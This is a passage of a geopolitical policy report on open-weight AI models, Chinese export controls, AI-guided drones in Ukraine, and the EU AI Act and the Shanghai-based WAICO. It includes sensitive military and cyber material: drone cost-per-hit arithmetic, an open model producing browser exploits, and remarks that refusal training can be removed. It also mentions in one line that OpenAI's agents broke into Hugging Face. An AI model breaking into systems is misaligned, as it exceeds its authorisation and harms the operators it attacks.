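The computation needed to reach a given level of capability also falls. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the second figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index to GPT-5's 150, with about one-eleventh of the computation. Some of the saving may come from distillation. Lower training costs let more companies compete, but they do not necessarily shorten the lag, because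 the leader can spend the same money on a better model.

People who change employers take with them knowledge that no paper contains, such as which expensive experiments failed. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI. The effect of such moves is hard to judge because nobody outside the companies can observe what a new employee brings.

Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies make distillation harder and Washington restricts rented chips. The estimate has no published method, but it is plausible because both of these ways of catching up became harder in the same autumn.

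### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Even if the lag stays the same, open models could fall further behind in what they can do. Suppose some measure of capability, such as the length of task a model can finish, doubles every T months. If open models are L months behind, the ratio between the frontier and the best open model is

R = 2^(L/T)

If open models lag by four months and capability doubles every four months, R is 2. If capability instead doubles every two months, the same lag makes R 4. Open developers would have to cut their lag to two months to keep R at 2.

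The difference in capability between closed and open models can also grow while the ratio stays constant. If the best closed model can finish tasks that take a person 16 hours and the best open model can finish tasks that take 8, the difference is 8 hours. If both figures double every four months, after a year they would be 128 and 64 hours, a difference of 64 hours.

But the result depends on the scale. Epoch's index has risen in a straight line, so a constant lag means a constant gap in points, and nobody knows how to convert those points into money or military advantage. The formula does explain why the speed of progress and the frontier premium, which Winter-Levy treats as separate variables, tend to rise together. If followers always need the same number of months to catch up, faster progress gives the leader a larger advantage.

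For many purposes, a model only has to be good enough for the job. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), no one used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. By the time Kimi K3 appeared, open models had become commercial competitors, even though they were about as far behind (95 days, by Raschka's count) as they had been in R1's time (130 days).

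An attacker also needs only a model that can beat the target's defences. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Better closed models protected those users only if someone used the models to speed up the update. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and the number of months matters more to them than the ratio.

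### Who makes the open models

Chinese companies, above all Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have led in open models for most of 2026. American companies are trying to catch up. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released open models for businesses in October (PYMNTS, *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*), and Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models. That makes it the best American open model, but it is still almost three months behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

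Other countries, including American allies, build on Chinese open-weight models. Rakuten based what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek V3, with some money from a government programme. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives both examples and warns that an institution that can spread a resource can also ration it.

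Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, presents Chinese open models as a way for countries to avoid depending on American firms whose terms an American president can change. Researchers in Montreal, for example, have trained a version of Qwen on 20 African languages without building a model from scratch. But he also writes that "renting is not building", and the same is true of downloading. The Montreal group can keep its copy indefinitely, but it cannot make Alibaba publish the next Qwen. Rohozinski also worries about governments and companies relying on a foreign model's judgement, and owning a copy does not remove that reliance.

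Beijing has been considering how to control the supply. In July Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft covers models ranked among the world's top ten and those with at least 2 trillion parameters, a size Kimi K3 has already reached. Shivam lists another threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, which is 17 times what Kimi K2.5 used. The two reports on the draft differ on whether the thresholds cover every large model or only those trained on "important data".

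Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Such a licence might be little burden to Moonshot, but the requirement would give Beijing a legal way to refuse one. China already has jurisdiction over the developers, so it would then meet both of Farrell and Newman's conditions for using a chokepoint. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft as Beijing letting the models out while making clear that it could stop them.

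The threat would take time to work. If China stopped all new releases tomorrow, foreign users would keep their copies and could later move to Ergo or its successors, which would initially set them back about three months. Before December the best American substitute was probably older, so Amazon's release has already reduced China's leverage. The use of open models and control over existing copies are decentralised, but production remains centralised in a few companies, most of which answer to one government.

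### Two poles in AI research

Knowledge can spread more freely than models, since reading a published paper doesn't require eight expensive chips. Published AI research has shifted towards China. Hung finds that mainland China's share of the world's AI publications rose from under 5 per cent in 2000 to nearly 36 per cent in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 per cent to under 25. China has also recently had the largest share of highly cited papers. These figures leave out much of what companies know, and only about half the papers in the database record where their authors worked.

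In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) counted joint authorship and citations between countries in almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Raw counts favour large countries. In 2021, Italy wrote 198 joint papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but France accounted for only 5 per cent of Italy's collaborations and 15 per cent of Tunisia's. To correct for this, they built random networks in which each country kept, on average, its total number of links and partners. They counted a tie as significant if it was more than two standard deviations stronger than in the random networks.

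By this test the United States had significant ties with 46 countries in 2017–2021 and China with 17. The two had no significant tie with each other, and although their joint work has grown since 2000, it has grown more slowly than expected from the growth of their research. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

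A single map of blocs can be misleading. Taiwan, for example, hosts only American clouds and makes the chips that Washington denies to China. The study's data on AI papers also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the first chip controls, so some of these countries may have changed direction since. And the two poles describe partnerships, but people can learn from the results without being partners, as a Polish engineer can by reading Chinese and American papers. Collaboration matters most for knowledge that people pass on by working together, which the countries close to both sides are best placed to obtain.

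### Whether open release will continue

Since DeepSeek published R1, observers have predicted that Beijing would eventually force Chinese developers to close their models, as Webster (2026) recounts in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. They argue partly from the danger of open weights. A developer can correct a closed model's safeguards or withdraw the model, but cannot undo a mistake in open weights after releasing them. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, one critic argues that attackers benefit first, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

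Companies also have a financial reason to withhold weights. Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and a company that has paid to train a model that large may not want competitors to sell access to it. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen 4. Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, offered Muse Spark only as a service.

Supporters of open release can point out that the predictions have so far been wrong. Webster quotes Xi Jinping's call in July to "encourage open source", although Xi asked for security and control in the same speech. Open models have also helped with cyber defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that defences developed against one attack can stop millions more. Developers that are behind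 also have a commercial reason to publish, since a free model can win users who would not pay for a second-best one. That reason weakens as they catch up, which may be why Alibaba has changed course.

Some developers are trying to publish safer open-weight models. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). In November, Moonshot and Tencent released models with reduced hacking abilities (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). If the companies only trained these models to refuse hacking requests, users will probably undo that training. Removing their hacking knowledge would last longer, but a model that is good at finding bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit.

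Ending open release would require every developer near the frontier to stop, because one release is enough to give everyone a copy. Perhaps a dozen companies can currently train such models, nearly all of them American or Chinese, so those two governments could stop most open releases between them. Ending open release would be impossible if hundreds of companies could train these models. The US government has not tried to stop it, and its voluntary system for reviewing new models reportedly leaves out open ones. An agreement would also not affect earlier releases, so anyone who had kept a copy of GLM-5.3 could still use it to write $1,000 browser attacks.

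## Drones and military AI in the war in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use AI that anyone can download. Russian developers adapt open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for military use, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukrainian engineers adapt open-source image-recognition software to run on small, cheap chips inside drones. A few soldiers with such a drone can hit a moving vehicle several kilometres away, which once took an expensive guided missile. But many of the parts, satellite links and intelligence used in these strikes come from very few suppliers.

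### How many drones each side makes

The most common type is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot steers into its target while watching video from its camera. Most production figures come from governments at war, which do not always count the same things.

| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 | 140,000 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | over 1.5 million |
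| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 4 million FPVs |
| 2026 | 7 million (plan) | over 7 million FPVs (plan) |

The Ukrainian figure for 2022 is from the Australian Army Research Centre, and the later ones are from Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). President Putin gave the Russian totals for 2023 and 2024. Ukraine's General Staff estimated those for 2025 and 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026).

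Other estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 range from TechRadar's 5 or 6 million drones of all kinds to the 8 or 9 million FPVs alone that a serving soldier predicts in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). State purchases provide a partial check on these estimates. By October, the defence ministry's FPV contracts were 54 per cent higher than in all of 2025, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026). If total output grew at the same rate, it would reach between 6 and 7 million. The larger increase in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is in deliveries to the ministry, so it overstates the growth of production.

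The Russian figures are less certain. TechRadar also cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of only 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year, less than half the General Staff's figure for 2025. The General Staff has a reason to choose the higher number if it wants more help from allies. Russia may have caught up with Ukraine since 2023, but these sources are not enough to establish that.

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 successful, video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025 and credited drones with four out of five targets destroyed or damaged (Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026)). By September 2026, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of strikes at over 95 per cent (Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026)). Ukraine built 4 million drones in 2025, so the ministry's count comes to about one hit for every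 five drones built. This ratio is rough because some of those drones were built for reconnaissance, and a bomber drone can strike many times.

### What a hit costs

In July 2026 a $400 FPV destroyed a Russian Mi-28 attack helicopter worth $19 million, according to Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*. The price of the helicopter would buy 47,500 such drones, nearly as many as the 50,000 that Germany paid for from the same manufacturer. Successes like this make headlines, while the drones that miss do not. If a drone costs c and has a probability p of hitting, the average cost of a hit is

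K = c / p

If a drone costs $400 and has a 15 per cent hit rate, the cost per hit (K) is about $2,700. That is far less than the price of a helicopter or a tank, but nearly seven times the price of one drone.

Defence against drones has become cheaper too. Just Security, a law and policy journal, prices a Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone at about $2,500 and an American Patriot missile at more than $3 million. Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, and Ukraine fired about 700 in four winter months. The price comparison holds only for targets that both weapons can stop, and a Sting can't stop a ballistic missile. But each drone that a Sting brings down saves a Patriot for a missile that nothing else in Ukraine's arsenal can reliably intercept.

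### What the AI on a drone does

An FPV pilot needs a radio link to send commands and receive video. Jamming can break the link, and so can a hill or a building as the drone descends. Terminal guidance lets the drone fly the last few hundred metres without the link. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen, and a small computer on the drone then tracks that part of the image and steers the drone until impact.

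Target recognition helps at an earlier stage. A model trained on labelled pictures finds a tank or a gun in the video and points it out to the operator. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that this worked at about 1 kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. Drones can also navigate by camera when satellite navigation fails.

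According to the same study, autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. This is the most widely quoted figure for the benefit. The study relied on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, who had reason to be enthusiastic, and a strike could count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius". In a smaller set of results reported by RBC-Ukraine, one guidance module hit its target in all of its first 10 trial launches, but a brigade that used it in combat hit with only about half of its first 20.

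The formula for K gives the most that an army should pay for such a module. If a module raises the hit rate from p₁ to p₂, it lowers the cost of a hit as long as its own price m satisfies

m < c (p₂/p₁ − 1)

If the module raises a $400 drone's success rate from 15 to 75 per cent, it breaks even at a price of 400 × (5 − 1) = $1,600. At the 50 per cent that the brigade achieved, the break-even price is about $930, so a module that costs twice as much as the drone would still pay for itself.

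In September 2026 Ukraine ran its first large drone trial with the same conditions for every manufacturer. The Ministry of Defence describes it in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (Brave1 is the state's defence technology cluster). Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, which required their drones to hit the target at least twice in three attempts.

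A system with a true hit rate of p passes that test with probability 3p² − 2p³. If all seven systems were equally good, six passes would suggest a hit rate of about 76 per cent, close to the figure from the interviews. But seven systems that hit half the time would still get six or more passes in about 6 per cent of such trials. The ministry also does not mention jamming in its description, although jamming is the main reason for having the module.

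### How far autonomy has gone

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance became common on short-range first-person-view drones during 2025 and on fixed-wing drones with a range of about 150 miles in spring 2026. Axe thinks the longer-range drones may prove decisive because they hit supply convoys far behind the front. The ministry reported that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but it did not publish the starting number, so nobody outside the armed forces can tell what share of strikes AI now guides.

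In nearly all these Ukrainian systems, a person still chooses what to attack. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the work of bringing down a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. The operator picks the Shahed from a display, and the interceptor does the rest. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain for years, because a drone that makes an error on a long unsupervised flight could attack friendly troops or civilians.

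Russia has probably gone further with its V2U drone. Ukrainian technicians who took one apart found no equipment for an operator to control it, but found a computer able to run recognition software. CSIS concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous and selects its own targets. The wreckage is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't show how often the V2U picks the right target. Russia has kept using the V2U even though it has killed or injured civilians, so an army that tolerates more mistakes may be able to automate sooner with the same technology.

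### Parts from China and America

Drone assembly is one of the least centralised kinds of production in military AI. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). By comparison, perhaps a dozen companies worldwide can train a model near the frontier.

Many of the motors and batteries in Ukrainian FPVs come from China, which banned sales of important drone components to Ukraine. Ukrainian firms have bought through intermediaries and made more parts themselves. Drone output has still roughly doubled each year, so the ban has probably raised costs more than it has limited production. It could do much more harm if China also stopped sales through intermediaries. Ukrainian factories can wind their own motors, but the magnets inside them need rare earths that have required a Chinese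 export licence since 2025.

Russia depends on American electronics in a similar way. CSIS's study of Russia identified 705 AI-related components from recovered drones. American firms had supplied 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors, while Chinese firms had supplied less than 9 per cent of the total. The count leaves out motors and batteries, so it does not show that Russia can do without China. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial chips, and sanctions did not keep them out of Russian weapons. Washington has legal authority over the companies that design them, but that authority is hard to use once resellers hold millions of cheap chips. Nvidia's best accelerators cost far more and have fewer buyers, which makes them easier to trace, although smugglers still obtain some.

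### Satellite links and American intelligence

Ukrainian units use Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, to share video, direct artillery and control some larger drones. In September 2022 Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, refused a request to extend the service to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet there. Farrell and Newman's theory concerns governments that give orders to the operators of hubs, but here the hub was Starlink and Musk made the decision himself.

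Russian troops had also been using Starlink through black-market terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine blocked the terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list. Russian units lost their connections, and Ukrainian forces retook some ground in the south-east within weeks. Military analysts linked these gains to the block, though its effect is hard to separate from other factors there. SpaceX could exclude one side without cutting off the other because it could tell the terminals apart, which Anthropic could not do with its users four months later.

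In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, Washington paused arms deliveries to Ukraine and then the sharing of intelligence. The satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian users' access to images that the American government had bought. Russian troops meanwhile drove Ukraine out of much of the territory it held in Russia's Kursk region. They had begun that offensive before the pause, so the loss of intelligence may have hastened the retreat but did not start it. The political effect is easier to see. On 11 March, within a week of losing the intelligence, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington lifted the pause the same day.

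Ukraine's allies have since tried to fill the gap. President Macron claimed in January 2026 that France was supplying two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. That share is impossible to check, and even if it is accurate, Europe still lacks some kinds of intelligence, such as satellite warning of missile launches. Ukraine has its own system, DELTA, for combining reports and video into one picture of the battlefield, but it also uses targeting software from the American company Palantir, which must obey American law.

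### Battlefield data on Ukraine's terms

Ukraine controls a scarce resource in its labelled battlefield data. Its Avengers AI Labs platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames of tanks, guns, soldiers and drones. The defence ministry says models trained on this data analyse over 100,000 video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of targets (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

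On 24 August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's platform for training drone AI. Ukraine protects its troops by removing identifying details from the data and delaying its release (Livingstone, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). British companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the dataset. Up to 12 companies may take part at first, and their proposals must meet both countries' military needs (UK Ministry of Defence, *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*). In return, Britain offers help from its universities and companies, including work on low-power chips for drones (UK Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, 2026).

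These terms give Ukraine the sort of control that a developer of closed models has. British companies will have to keep returning for new images, because armies change their camouflage and equipment, and a recognition model gets worse without recent examples. Harari's argument about data and power, which fits public text poorly, fits this case better. Ukraine's advantage would shrink after a ceasefire as its images aged. Russia also has a comparable stock of images, which it could share with its own partners.

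### Spread to other armies and armed groups

Governments outside the war have begun to buy drones tested in it. On 1 July 2026 Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones, to the US Army. The Pentagon has ordered another 1,320 strike drones from a Ukrainian company, Japan has signed a contract with the manufacturer SkyFall, and Denmark may build SkyFall's drones at home. TechRadar reports a Ukrainian official's claim that six drone cooperation agreements are complete and that more than 20 other countries are working towards one.

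Drone designs have also spread without their makers' consent. Iran supplied Russia with the Shahed, and Russia now makes its own versions. The United States, which has the world's largest defence budget, deployed a drone modelled on the Shahed to the Middle East in December 2025. CSIS found that an adversary could copy drone hardware within weeks, and that Ukraine encrypts its drones' on-board software because the software takes much longer to reproduce.

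Chatham House expects military spending to spread the AI industry to more countries. It names the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine as places where military and dual-use AI is growing, and thinks the benefits could reach their civilian companies, as Cold War contracts helped to create Silicon Valley. That could make the AI applications industry more multipolar, but is less likely to do so for frontier models. The AI in an FPV drone is a small model on a cheap chip, and a country may become very good at making those without getting any closer to building a data centre with 100,000 accelerators.

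Armed groups used drones before the full-scale war in Ukraine began and have continued to use them since. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone belonging to Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and the group later dropped grenades from quadcopters during the battle for Mosul. Hamas used small drones against Israeli observation towers and remote-controlled guns on 7 October 2023. In August 2025 a drone attack in Colombia brought down a police helicopter and killed at least 12 officers. The authorities blamed dissidents from the former FARC guerrilla movement.

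None of these attacks needed AI guidance, and a group with a few good pilots may see little reason to pay for it. The modules would be more useful to a group that faces an army with jammers or keeps losing its trained pilots. More than 200 companies in one country make AI drones, so some of the hardware will probably leak.

### Who can adopt a new way of fighting

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) sets out his adoption-capacity theory. To adopt a military innovation, a state or group needs enough money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. The more money and organisational capacity an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads.

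An expensive innovation that fits a military's existing habits favours rich states, while a cheap one that requires deep changes favours newcomers, which have fewer established branches and careers to protect. When an innovation requires both a lot of money and deep changes, most states look for an alternative, such as an alliance with a state that has it.

Cheap drones take little money or organisational capacity to adopt. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day, whereas manual flying had taken many hours of practice. AI therefore lowers the organisational requirement as well as the cost of a hit. Under Horowitz's theory, small armies and armed groups should adopt such weapons quickly, and the cases from Iraq to Colombia are consistent with this.

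Using AI to help command a large force is much harder. An army has to connect every drone, gun and sensor to one network, label a constant stream of video, and persuade commanders to act on what the software finds. Under the pressure of invasion, Ukraine has come to require that new unmanned systems contribute data to a shared picture of the battlefield. Swarms of drones that coordinate with one another were still limited to small experiments in early 2025. The theory predicts that few countries will manage all this soon, and that others will partner with those that do, as Britain has with Ukraine over its data.

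American drone output offers the theory only uncertain support. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, a small fraction of Ukraine's total, though it does not lack money. This low output may reflect low demand as much as resistance in the Pentagon, because the United States is not fighting a land war that uses up drones by the million. A more general weakness of the theory is that organisational capacity is hard to measure before one knows who succeeded. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a measure of how rigid they were, and his critics argued that size was a better one.

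Early in the war Russia's army looked too rigid to adapt, but it has since adopted drones on an enormous scale. According to CSIS, volunteers and civilian engineers develop designs such as the Molniya attack drone in workshops, and the state pays for mass production once a design has worked in battle. Private drone schools retrain pilots faster than the army's own schools do. An organisation that changes slowly can apparently adapt by relying on people outside it, provided that it lets them work.

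### Whether cheap precision weakens great powers

Drones are part of the reason Russia has not conquered Ukraine after more than four years, despite having nuclear weapons and a much larger population. Russian assault groups once numbered in the dozens, but now often consist of a few people, because drone pilots watch the front constantly and hit any larger group. Drones assembled in a workshop can destroy tanks and helicopters that a great power took decades to accumulate. On this evidence, cheap precision weapons make it harder for a strong state to seize a weaker neighbour's land.

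A contrary view is that strong states also learn to make cheap weapons, and make more of them. Ukraine built nearly six times as many drones as Russia in 2023, but if the General Staff is right, the two countries plan to build about the same number in 2026. Zelensky has cited Russian documents that set aside $12 billion in 2027 for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they attack (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Ukraine shoots down 55 per cent of the jet drones, so 45 of every 100 get through. If Russia launched twice as many, Ukraine would have to shoot down 77.5 per cent to keep the number that get through the same.

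Even cheap drones become expensive when an army needs millions of them. OSW (2025), a Polish state research centre, put Ukraine's 2025 budget for domestically made drones at about $18.5 billion. It estimated that a brigade needed around 2,500 first-person-view (FPV) drones a month but received several hundred. At $400 each, supplying a brigade in full would cost $1 million a month. An armed group can afford a few dozen drones for a raid or an assassination, but holding a front takes a national budget and, in Ukraine's case, billions of euros from the European Union.

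Cheap precision weapons have so far done more to stop great powers from taking territory than to make small powers their equals. Ukraine has fought with American intelligence, European money and Chinese parts, and a country without similar support and supplies could not expect the same result. Russia is also the weakest of the three great powers in industry and computing. China could make the same designs in far more factories, using motors, batteries and magnets from its own suppliers.

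## Competing rules and institutions for AI

No treaty governs the AI in Ukraine's and Russia's drones, and none limits how a country or company may build a frontier model. The rules that do exist come from several places, and some bind people who had no part in making them. A Malaysian data centre has to follow the American rule on rented chips because its owner needs American technology. The European Union relies on its market, since a company that wants European customers has to follow European law wherever it is based. The United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai control neither a vital supply nor a large market, so they depend on governments' consent.

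### What the European Commission can now do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that sell AI systems or models there. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sets insurance prices. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

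For the first year the Commission could not fine a developer that ignored these duties. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the developer 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €50 billion in turnover would risk a fine of €1.5 billion.

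The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Questioning companies is a much weaker step than taking a model off the market, but two American companies are answering to a foreign regulator for events that may have happened entirely outside Europe.

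### The Brussels effect and its conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to countries that never adopted them. A company must meet EU rules to sell in Europe. It can then sell the same product everywhere, or keep a second, less restricted version for other markets. Let S be the yearly cost of maintaining two versions and L the yearly loss from applying EU rules outside Europe, through extra costs and lost sales. The company sells one version worldwide if

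S > L

A company will serve Europe only if its profits there exceed the cost of complying with EU rules. Suppose it would lose €20 million by following an EU rule everywhere. If a second version of its product for other markets would cost €50 million, the company will follow the rule worldwide. If engineers can make that version with a setting that costs €1 million, the company will follow the rule only in Europe.

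Bradford lists five conditions for the Brussels effect. The market must be large, its regulators capable and its rules strict. The people or things the rules protect must be unable to move away, and companies must find it hard to make different versions of a product for different markets.

The EU has about 450 million mostly prosperous consumers who will not emigrate to escape the AI Act, so it meets the conditions on size and mobility. But suppliers can withhold their products. In September 2024 Meta released Llama models that could interpret images, under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones. Both companies mainly blamed European privacy and competition law, so the cases are weak evidence about the AI Act itself, but they show how easily a company can treat Europe separately,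 in Meta's case with one clause in a licence. Apple's later release suggests that the market is too valuable to abandon for long.

The most capable models that Europeans could not use in 2026 were Fable 5, which Washington stopped, and Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because it was dangerous.

Europe's capacity to enforce the Act is doubtful. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act. In Sweden, the telecoms regulator is checking whether companies label AI-generated content, but its assignment ends on 31 December 2026. Dagens PS' *2 december* (2026) found that the instructions for the agency replacing it do not mention supervision under the Act.

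The rules have also become less strict for now. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys by a year, to August 2028. Its drafters cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A company that sells hiring software worldwide therefore has little reason to redesign it for Europe yet.

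The same law added a ban, in force since 2 December, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Breaches can cost a company up to 7 per cent of turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a different law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

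How a company complies with a European rule determines whether it can offer a different version of its product elsewhere. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the law firm William Fry, lists measures that could satisfy the new ban. Some, such as cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse, change the model itself. Training a large model twice is expensive, so other countries will usually get the changed version too. A company can instead filter the model's output and turn the filter off outside Europe. The Brussels effect should therefore be strong for rules that companies meet during training and weak for rules they can meet with a filter or a label. If a developer chooses a filter, Europe's ban benefits users in Brazil only if the company leaves the filter on there.

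### The UN and the organisation in Shanghai

The UN has the widest membership, 193 states, and the least power over AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not delegates. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel is to publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. In August 2025 the Assembly also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a model or order anyone to change one. The panel could matter most to governments that have no testing centre of their own and would otherwise rely on what developers tell them.

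China wanted something more practical. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a conference in the city that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

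The treaty's terms appear to treat members equally. Each has one vote, and the council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column by Sytnik, a member of Russia's expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. By 12 August, China's foreign minister counted 38 founding states. If all of them ratified and voted, a two-thirds majority would take 26 votes, so 13 members could block a decision but China alone could not.

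China has other ways to influence WAICO. The organisation's headquarters are in Shanghai, and its treaty does not require the chair to rotate among members. Although WAICO is meant to help align technical standards, the treaty creates no independent body of technical experts. It also does not limit how much of the budget one donor may provide. If a small secretariat drafts the proposals and one government pays for most of the projects, members' equal votes may come too late to matter much. Members also have no binding arbitration for disputes.

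WAICO has done little so far. *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (Brasil de Fato, 2026) reported in November that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement. Beijing has promised 5,000 training places to developing countries and offered a weather-warning system to 30 of those countries. This aid comes from China more than from WAICO, but it meets a need that the UN does not. Sytnik observes that the UN can agree on principles but does not provide chips, cloud capacity or rights to models.

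No member of the G7 or the EU has joined WAICO. Seven of the 11 BRICS members have signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. WAICO therefore represents fewer governments than its name suggests, and very few that host a frontier developer. It could still affect how its members use AI, and *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that it needs no formal authority to do so. A ministry that trains its staff in Shanghai and runs its first projects on Chinese systems may keep buying them.

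### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

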